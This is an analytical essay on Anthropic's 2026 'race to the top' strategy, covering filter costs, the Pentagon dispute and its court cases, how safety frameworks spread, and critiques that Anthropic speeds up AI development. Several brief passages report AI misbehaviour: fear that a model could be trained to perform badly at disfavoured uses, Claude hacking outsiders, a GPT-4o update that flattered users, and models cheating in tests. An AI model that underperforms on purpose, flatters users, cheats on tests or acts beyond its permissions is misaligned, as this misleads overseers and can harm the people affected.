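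Amodei's answer to Calvin was the race to the top, which he said works only if the company practicing it is at the frontier. That may be true, but it is also a convenient belief for a company that wants to stay there, since the company can use it to justify releasing a model as easily as delaying one. Outsiders also can't check how much business Anthropic would have won with looser rules.

### What Anthropic tells investors

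A company that sells shares to the public must describe its risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic, which filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

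Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its capability gains compared with competitors' and may affect revenue growth and business results, EconoTimes reports. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that safety assessments may also lead the company to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use. These warnings are weak evidence of what safety has cost, because lawyers put nearly every conceivable risk into a prospectus. The delayed training run is stronger evidence because the company reports that it happened.

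*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a close reading of the filing by a writer who follows AI developers. He thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and tries to sound like a normal company. If sacrifice were mainly a sales pitch, one might expect the company to play it up for investors, though a company may boast to customers about what it hides from shareholders.

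Mowshowitz also lists the data rule for Fable 5 among possible reasons for a disappointing third quarter, in which revenue grew "only" 45 percent from the previous quarter. His other candidates are unpopular versions of Claude Opus, a strong rival in OpenAI's Astra, and the time of year. Nobody can separate these effects using the published figures. Ramp's payment data don't show a large loss of customers, but a firm that kept its Claude subscription and took its biology questions elsewhere would not appear in those data as a loss.

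Weak safeguards also have costs, which rarely appear in quarterly results until something goes wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A filter that prevented one such incident could save its developer far more than the developer had ever lost in sales because of it. But a developer cannot lose more than everything it has, so even if it fears ruin, it will count only part of the harm to others.

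Sharma, who works on international AI standards, suggests that boards should calculate what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, including the computing bills that would continue. Anthropic's bills are growing, and EconoTimes puts its committed infrastructure spending at $900.9 billion, about 27 times its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Such commitments make it harder for the company to repeat the four-month wait for Mythos. The warnings did not deter investors, and on November 19 the shares opened 34 percent above the offering price.

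### Which costs fall as filters improve

The cost of a filter's mistakes can fall quickly. Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent within two months of launching Fable 5, and in November it reported further reductions in false positives. In the extended version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, these reductions lower k, the net cost of safety. But a filter makes the most mistakes just after launch, when a new model's lead over its rivals is worth the most.

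Some overblocking also returns as models improve. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it widened the filter because its newer models could help with more kinds of research. In August, Fable 5 still passed flagged biology requests to the weaker Opus 5. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, came with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, and in late October it answered just over a third of BioTIER's harmless prompts. As the cheaper models become more capable, more customers run into strict filters.

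Better classifiers will help least with research that has both good and bad uses. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier that uses only the text can't distinguish a drug developer from an attacker when they send the same request, so the AI developer has to know who is asking.

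Anthropic now has a verification program that gives life science professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards. For a large drug company that qualifies, the filter then means only some paperwork and a wait. A student or a two-person startup may not qualify, and can get an answer the same afternoon from a rival that doesn't check.

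## The Pentagon dispute as a test of what refusing a customer costs

A strict filter loses its developer a little business from each of many customers, so the total is hard to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic lost one very large customer, the US Defense Department, for refusing to allow two uses of Claude. The lawsuits that followed made much of the record public.

### From negotiation to blacklist

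Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the events, most of which neither side disputed. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

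That fall the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

- January 9, 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.
- February 24: Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. On the same day Anthropic loosened its own safety framework, as City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports.
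- February 26: Amodei publicly refused.
- February 27: President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the military and some others to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks.
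- March 4: Anthropic received the formal letter. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

The label had a much narrower legal effect than Hegseth had announced. He relied partly on a law that lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems used for national security. That law gives him no power over other agencies, or over what military contractors buy for unrelated work. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected.

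### The two companies' limits compared

The table draws on Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the terms described in Lin's order, and the contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful national security uses except two | "All lawful purposes", in line with existing safety and oversight rules |
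| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons, even if lawful | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires a human |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate limit | None where the same rules require a human to approve |
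| Intelligence work | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed | Agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |
| Enforcement | By contract only | Model stays in the cloud, with OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff |

The main difference is who sets the limit. Anthropic's limit on weapons would hold even if the department rewrote its policy. OpenAI's clause applies only where the law or the department already requires human control. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. The company also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. That argument is reasonable for a weapon that must work without a connection, but weaker for a drone with a reliable data link.

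OpenAI's terms are easier to enforce, at least in theory, because the company can run and update its own classifiers. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He later apologized for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

### When another supplier steps in

A refusal may change who gets paid without changing what the customer does. Suppose that a customer wants help with something harmful. Let q be the chance that another supplier takes the job, and r the share of the harm that the second supplier's terms still allow. Compared with saying yes to everything, the refusal then prevents a share of the harm equal to

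1 − qr.

If a replacement is certain (q = 1) and has no limits (r = 1), the refusal prevents nothing. If the chance of a replacement is 90 percent (q = 0.9) and its limits would stop half the harm (r = 0.5), the refusal prevents 55 percent of the expected harm.

For the Pentagon, q was close to 1. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael saying that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026). *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Palantir, whose Maven system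 had used Claude for the military, said the change had not disrupted operations. Both men had reasons to say the switch went well, and it took seven months. But Michael also called depending on a single model a mistake. The department now wants several, so the next developer that refuses will be easier to replace.

Outsiders can't tell whether the new models are being used for either purpose Anthropic refused to allow. Anthropic said its two exceptions had never affected a government mission, and OpenAI said the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and wasn't planning any. The dispute may have been entirely about future uses.

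Two replies to the argument from substitution concern r. The first is that the replacement contract did carry limits, and the second is that a public refusal can change what the next supplier is able to accept. The contract language OpenAI first published lacked its explicit ban on domestic surveillance, including the part about purchased data. OpenAI announced the addition on March 2, three days after making the deal. It says it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible, and the timing suggests that the public argument helped bring about the change. OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer. Its own staff may have added to the pressure. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, and developers compete hard for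 such people.

However, a supplier that has watched a rival lose its federal business may ask the government for fewer concessions. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same punishment.

A developer is also harder to replace when its model is better than anyone else's. In April, while the department was phasing out Claude, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA were already deploying it.

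### What happened to Anthropic's business

The canceled agreement was small for a company of Anthropic's size, worth at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies then dropped Claude, and one business partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company told the court that if all the measures stood, it could lose at least half of its defense-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. Anthropic had an incentive to give the court a high estimate, and the worst case did not happen because Lin blocked the measures on March 26.

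Some consumers rewarded the refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store chart within days, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The chart mainly reflects recent downloads, so it doesn't measure how many new users stayed, paid or canceled a ChatGPT subscription. Any users who left ChatGPT in protest were too few to stop its growth.

The dispute didn't drive away ordinary businesses either. Between January and April, around the time of the dispute, the share of firms paying Anthropic in Ramp's payment data rose by about 15 percentage points, almost three times its gain in the previous three months. Better coding models may explain this faster growth just as well as the dispute does.

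Anthropic's revenue reached about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The growth began before the refusal. Working back from Fortune's quarterly growth rates, revenue was already about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, more than three times the figure for the third quarter of 2025, and two of that quarter's three months were almost over when Amodei refused. The refusal may have attracted some customers and driven away others, but no similar company stayed out of the dispute to provide a comparison. Still, a developer can lose the Pentagon as a customer and keep growing very fast, at least when a court blocks the wider penalties within a month.

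### The government's argument

The government had a better case than Trump and Hegseth made in their posts, which called Anthropic "woke" and arrogant. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and voters can remove the people who give the orders, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If the law allows too much surveillance, Congress can change it for every agency and supplier, whereas a contract term covers only one product and lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Somebody also has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, and a commander can't wait for a supplier's lawyers in the middle of an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception. Since only a few companies can build frontier models, they could together deny an elected government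 a power that the law gives it.

The government also worried about the model itself. A developer trains its own judgments into a model, and the customer can't easily inspect them. A developer that objects to a use could train the next version to perform badly at it. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas finding that the department "reasonably feared" something like this.

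I think this argument is stronger against Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance than against its limit on autonomous weapons. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it thought current models were too unreliable, and a manufacturer is entitled to say what its product can't safely do. It objected to mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. That is a political judgment about conduct that may be lawful, so it is fair to ask why a company should make it. Anthropic answered that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

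At most, the argument justifies buying from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the handover. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that the government needs no extraordinary powers to switch suppliers.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had based the label on two laws. On August 27 Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims in California. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The department had warned that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during an operation, but Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Lin also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Three days before Hegseth declared the company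 a danger, he had threatened to declare it essential to national security. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier. Huamani (2026) wrote in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that the government was likely to contest the ruling.

The second law, from 2018, sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the label, and on September 25 it upheld the label by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, explains how the judges divided. The law covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. The majority held that only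 the supplier's actions matter, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was aiming at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce a limit that the department finds unreasonable.

The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but does not revive Hegseth's ban on all other business with Anthropic. The decision also makes refusing riskier for other developers, since a supplier that insists on a limit could now receive a security label as well as lose the contract. OpenAI's approach of tying its limits to existing law looks safer for a supplier than Anthropic's. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials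 from both parties told the court that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors".

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and by November 20 the court had not decided whether it would. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that it probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

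## How one developer's practice spreads to the others

Three days after agreeing to replace Anthropic at the Pentagon, OpenAI added an explicit ban on domestic surveillance to its contract. The ban was part of the limit over which Anthropic had lost the work. Anthropic's strategy, the race to the top, depends on rivals often taking up its practices in this way. Amodei writes that the founders wanted AI to end up less dangerous with Anthropic in the industry than without it. By that standard, rivals have to adopt good practices because of Anthropic, and the benefit has to outweigh any harm Anthropic does by adding a strong competitor to the race.

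### The channels

Publication is the easiest channel to document, because rivals can cite a method by name. In December 2022 Anthropic described constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles. Two years later DeepSeek wrote in the technical report on its V3 model that it had used the constitutional AI approach to get feedback on questions with no checkable answer. But this method also saves money on human raters and makes a chatbot more useful, so DeepSeek had good commercial reasons to adopt it. A published safeguard that loses customers won't spread as easily.

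Amodei gives the most detail about recruits. He writes that Anthropic has hired thousands of people, and that many came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each new hire to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

Hiring could push developers to adopt safety practices that customers don't demand. Buyers have little reason to pay for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, but a researcher with several job offers may care a great deal whether an employer has one, and few people can do the work. However, Amodei doesn't name a specific practice or company, and a rival can compete for recruits without adopting a safety practice, by talking about it in job interviews or offering more money.

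Customers and reporters sometimes also spread one developer's practice to the others, according to Amodei. Customers would mostly spread reliability and data protection, judging by what businesses pay for. Reporters can quickly spread any practice they can see. The pressure can also fall on the supposed safety leader. Anthropic gave up the hidden limits on Fable 5 a day after the launch, while bloggers and the press complained loudly.

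A law can change the practices of developers that recruits and customers can't influence. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic wants the law to go further and require developers to report regularly on their overall risk. It had already promised to publish such reports under its own policy of February 2026. A developer that already bears the expense of a practice gains when the law imposes that expense on its rivals, so its safety and commercial motives align unusually well here.

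### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The later counts in the table come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and its March and December 2025 updates, all by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

| Date | Developers with a framework | Event |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | Anthropic publishes the first |
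| December 2023 | 2 | OpenAI follows after 3 months |
| May 2024 | 3 | Google DeepMind follows after 8 months; 16 companies promise frameworks at a summit in Seoul |
| March 2025 | 12 | Meta, after 17 months, and eight others have followed |
| December 2025 | 12 | No change |

Most of the growth in the number of companies with frameworks came after the Seoul summit. The companies that signed there promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta published its framework a week before Paris. Four more companies joined the original sixteen signatories, and all twelve companies with frameworks were among these twenty. The number stopped growing after the deadline. If companies had published frameworks mainly because of recruits, customers and Anthropic's example, one would expect some companies outside the group to have published them too, and a few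 more frameworks to have appeared later in 2025.

Anthropic's influence is easier to see in what the companies wrote. According to Williams and Freund, many of them modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. So although governments set the deadline, much of the template probably came from Anthropic.

Anthropic credited the approach in its safety policy to ARC Evals, an outside group that later became METR. Before a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including how they would scale up responsibly. OpenAI announced in October 2023, a month after Anthropic's policy came out, that it was writing one too. It may have been reacting to Anthropic, to the summit, or to ideas already circulating among people who work on AI safety.

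Meta took 17 months to adopt a framework, which is a problem for the strategy whatever the reason for the delay. In Gan's main scenario the race lasts 18 months, so a safeguard that spread as slowly as frameworks did would reach the last developer about when the race ended.

Copying a framework is also much easier than copying the restraint it describes. SpaceXAI published a framework when it was still called xAI, but in SecureBio's tests its Grok 4.7 let through far more hazardous biology prompts than Claude Opus 5.5 did. Outsiders can still hold a developer to the commitments in its published framework, at least until the developer changes them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause.

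In the same revision, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works better than its own, if it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund think this supports a race to the top and encourage other companies to make the same promise. But a company has little reason to resist a better safeguard that costs no more than the one it has. The safeguards that rivals are slow to copy are mostly the expensive ones, which the promise doesn't cover.

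### Documents on how a model should behave

In May 2023, Anthropic published Claude's constitution, the list of principles it used in constitutional AI. Almost exactly a year later, in May 2024, OpenAI published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. This looks like another case of OpenAI following Anthropic.

DeepMind published the rules for its experimental chatbot Sparrow in September 2022, and Anthropic openly borrowed from them for its constitution. In February 2023 OpenAI released part of the guidelines it gave to the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, after users had complained that the chatbot was politically biased. Anyone selling a chatbot to the public would face questions about who decides what it may say, so the developers all had a reason to write down their rules, whether or not they were copying each other.

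The documents also had different purposes. The 2023 constitution was a set of short principles for the model to apply during training. The Model Spec explained whose instructions come first when OpenAI, a business building on the model and a user disagree, and it gave examples of good and bad replies. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution that, like the Model Spec, set out how the model should treat instructions from the developer, businesses and users. Anthropic placed the text in the public domain, as OpenAI had done with the Model Spec a year earlier. Any copying by then went in both directions, which is still consistent with a race to the top but gives Anthropic less of the credit.

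Publishing a description of how a model should behave doesn't ensure that the model follows it. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec included a rule against flattering users, but two months later the company shipped a GPT-4o update that flattered them. The document was still useful because critics could point to OpenAI's own rule without having to argue that flattery was bad.

### Holding back models that can hack

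Staged release is older than Anthropic. OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, released its text generator GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, citing the danger of misuse.

In 2026 developers began to restrict models because of the models' hacking ability, and the order of events again only partly fits the idea that one developer led and the others followed.

- In February OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex its first "High" rating for cybersecurity and began checking the identity of people who wanted to use its models for sensitive security work.
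- In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to about fifty organizations that defend or maintain important software. It had no public version at all.
- A week later OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests than the standard GPT-5.4, to vetted defenders. It planned to admit thousands of them.

OpenAI was therefore first to check who was asking, and Anthropic was first to keep a whole model from the public. Anthropic's restriction cost much more, because it gave up all public sales of its best model for months. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.4 to everyone and held back only a version with looser safeguards. OpenAI had not adopted the expensive part of Anthropic's practice, which was giving up public sales, so counting both restrictions as "staged release" would give the false impression that the whole practice had spread in a week.

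A week is also a short time to react. OpenAI may have hurried its announcement because of Mythos, but it had been building the program since at least February. The two companies also had a common reason to act, since their models became capable of dangerous hacking at around the same time and OpenAI's own framework required safeguards for any model rated "High". That framework came three months after Anthropic's in 2023, so Anthropic may have had some influence on OpenAI's 2026 decision even if Mythos played no part.

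In June 2026 Amodei wrote that he was encouraged to see Anthropic's peers "come around to the same positions" the company had advocated for years. He was writing about public policy, where a company can change its position without delaying a product.

### Whether Chinese developers follow

Chinese developers have adopted some of the methods and commitments, but little of the restraint. DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI shows that published research reaches them quickly. Three Chinese developers, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed all three as signatories without a framework in 2025. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed similar commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk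 management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025.

Staged release has hardly spread, because most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models. That matters more now that one Chinese model, GLM-5.3, is nearly as good at hacking as Mythos.

Several of Amodei's channels barely reach China. Few engineers choose between a job at Anthropic and one at DeepSeek, so few can tell DeepSeek why they turned it down. Anthropic has also turned away companies under Chinese control, as Constantin reports, so those companies can't get used to Claude's safeguards and then ask a Chinese supplier for the same. The remaining channels are published research and agreements between governments.

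### The objection that a careful leader speeds up everyone

Many of Anthropic's critics accept that it has improved its rivals' habits, but they object to its effect on the pace of development. Anthropic says it has to be at or near the front to influence other developers, and a company that stays at the front gives the others a reason to go faster.

Zarkesh (2026), who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic, makes this argument in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024 and quit in the summer of 2026. Zarkesh writes that the company at first doubted whether it should do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see it as desirable to push toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. People who believe their company is more responsible than its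 competitors can easily justify each step.

Zarkesh gives Anthropic a lot of credit, including for its safety research, its work on regulation and its decision to move a substantial number of capability researchers to safety. But Zarkesh also thinks the company has significantly accelerated the race: it has pushed the frontier forward, Chinese developers have trained their models on Claude's answers, and OpenAI and Google have come under more pressure to concentrate on self-improving AI.

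The letter's most original point is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, because it justifies its speed partly by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. This distrust corresponds to enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it makes a race more dangerous even if nobody's abilities change. If the leader is 0.2 ahead, a rise in the runner-up's enmity from 0.5 to 1 halves the safety level the leader can maintain, from 0.4 to 0.2. An altruistic company that deeply distrusts its rivals could therefore make them less careful.

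The same model gives a rough estimate of how much risk an extra competitor adds. With an enmity of 1, adding a third developer to a race between two raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 75 percent. The model has no way for one developer's good example to improve the others, so this eight-point increase doesn't account for any reduction in risk from a race to the top.

Calvin's criticism in October was more specific. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the nine items. Four are about going faster: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. The other five are about rules and candor. They include the dropped commitment to pause, a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law, and a letter to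 Congress in which Anthropic attributed Claude's hacking of outsiders to a misconfiguration. Calvin also quoted a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place", which is the assumption behind the whole strategy.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026), who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he isn't sure what is right for someone who expects others to build a deadly technology anyway. But he is sure that anyone who takes on the job of building it also takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. On this view, setting a good example for competitors by racing more safely falls well short of that duty. The day before Soares's post, the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* that it was joining a coalition of public figures with a similar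 complaint, that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, posted to the forum LessWrong on November 29, CA23 (2026) attacks a different part of the plan. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behavior that the company means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then stop and use its lead for alignment research. The lead would have to be long enough to be useful, and CA23 expects it to be less than a month. An earlier post, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, raised the same doubt and added that a company would find it awkward to move all its capability researchers to other work at the crucial moment. Anthropic has since moved some of them, so that part of the plan looks less hopeless than it did.

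CA23 also lists points in Anthropic's favor: it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, commercial success helps a company influence policy, and Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's. The last point is weaker now, because OpenAI's best models cheated less often than Anthropic's in tests that Gray Swan published two days later.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

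Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for about 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, the company had made as much progress in one year as in the two years from October 2023. Amodei published his first call for a slower pace on September 12, in the middle of this investigation.

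The doubling is a central guess. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. The figure is 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The evidence comes mostly from tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower.

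In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the result did not surprise him but surprised many others, including METR's own team. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own framework. A model meets that threshold if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

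These findings support the claim that Anthropic is pushing the frontier, but the objection depends on how much faster OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek is moving as a result, which the findings don't show. The lower figure of 1.4 might mean that the rest of the field has sped up less than Anthropic has, which would be mild evidence against the idea that Anthropic speeds up the other developers. The lower figure might also come from how extra models change the earlier trend.

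Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could learn from it how to develop AI faster. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic tries to publish what makes AI safer while keeping secret what would speed up its development. This helps, but Anthropic can't hide everything, because once it releases a model, rivals know what is possible and can train on the model's answers.

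### Amodei's reply

In his November essay, Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, but that its record still supports the strategy.

In his reply to Calvin a month earlier, he called the four items about speed ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, defended the changes to the framework as necessary flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the last three items better. He then listed costly decisions he had made, including the biology filter and the delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice. The list also shows that Anthropic is willing to lose money for safety, but Zarkesh never doubted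 that and was making a slightly different charge.

The stronger part of the reply is about what would happen without Anthropic. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. If several developers would have reached the same point a few months later without Anthropic, its presence speeds up AI by only those months. In return, the world gets a developer at the front that argues for regulation and lets outside evaluators in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei tends to assert, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who thinks the technical problem is much harder than that claim implies will worry more about each lost month.

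In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei writes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, just less powerfully. In October he had called the effect "hugely more effective" at the frontier. If the footnote is right, Anthropic could drop back a little and keep some of its influence. That weakens the case for leading, because only the extra influence would count against the extra speed.

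### Evidence that could settle it

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how delay affects risk. In its main scenario, a common delay of up to 12 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, or about 2.3 percentage points a month. If speeding up the race adds risk at the same rate, a developer that brings its end three months closer adds about seven points, and the practices it spreads have to remove at least that much to compensate. Gan's starting point is very pessimistic, and each month would presumably matter less with a milder one. The two sides disagree about how much such a developer speeds up the race and how much risk its practices remove, and nobody currently knows either number.

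METR could help with the first by repeating its study at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If their research sped up soon after Anthropic's big releases, and their staff linked the speedup to those releases, Zarkesh's case would be much stronger. Anthropic's recent delay of a training run by more than a month offers another test. If rivals kept to their own schedules, that would suggest they are less sensitive to Anthropic's pace than the critics assume, though they might respond more when a rival speeds up than when it slows down.

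Internal documents would be the best evidence on the second number. A rival's records might show managers adopting a safeguard because candidates kept mentioning Anthropic, or cutting a test short because Anthropic was about to launch. Both probably happen. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, but a subpoena would reveal what the company knows about its own speed, not what its rivals were thinking. Hiring data would be easier to get. If Amodei is right about recruits, the developers that lose the most candidates to Anthropic should be the first to copy its practices.

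One current test of whether a practice spreads is the use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September, and Sam Altman said at the time that he supported the idea. If OpenAI gives METR similar access and lets it publish, the practice will have spread as well as the promise. Even then, it will be hard to tell how much of that was due to Anthropic, because the White House Accord, signed the same month, encourages similar steps across the industry.

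## How a safer product changes what courts and regulators expect of rivals

In US product liability law, a safeguard that works in one company's product can help show that another company's product was defective. A developer may therefore have to explain to a jury why it didn't copy a rival's safeguard, even if it felt no pressure to do so from recruits or customers.

### The alternative-design test

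Many US courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if "a reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and not using it made the product "not reasonably safe". The injured person normally has to identify the alternative.

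The details vary by state. In California, once an injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Florida courts assess a design mainly by what consumers expect, but both sides can present evidence about alternative designs.

Two hypothetical chatbots, A and B, each have a million teenage users. In January, A's developer starts estimating users' ages. If a user who is probably a minor talks about self-harm, A drops any role-play and gives the number of a crisis line. B has neither feature. In June, a 15-year-old comes to serious harm after weeks of talking to B about self-harm, and the family sues.

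1. The family can name a specific alternative. They don't have to invent a safer chatbot, because A's developer has already built one.
2. A has run the safeguard for five months, so B's developer can't easily call it impossible.
3. A's accounts show the cost. Suppose it is $2 million a year, including subscriptions lost to false alarms.
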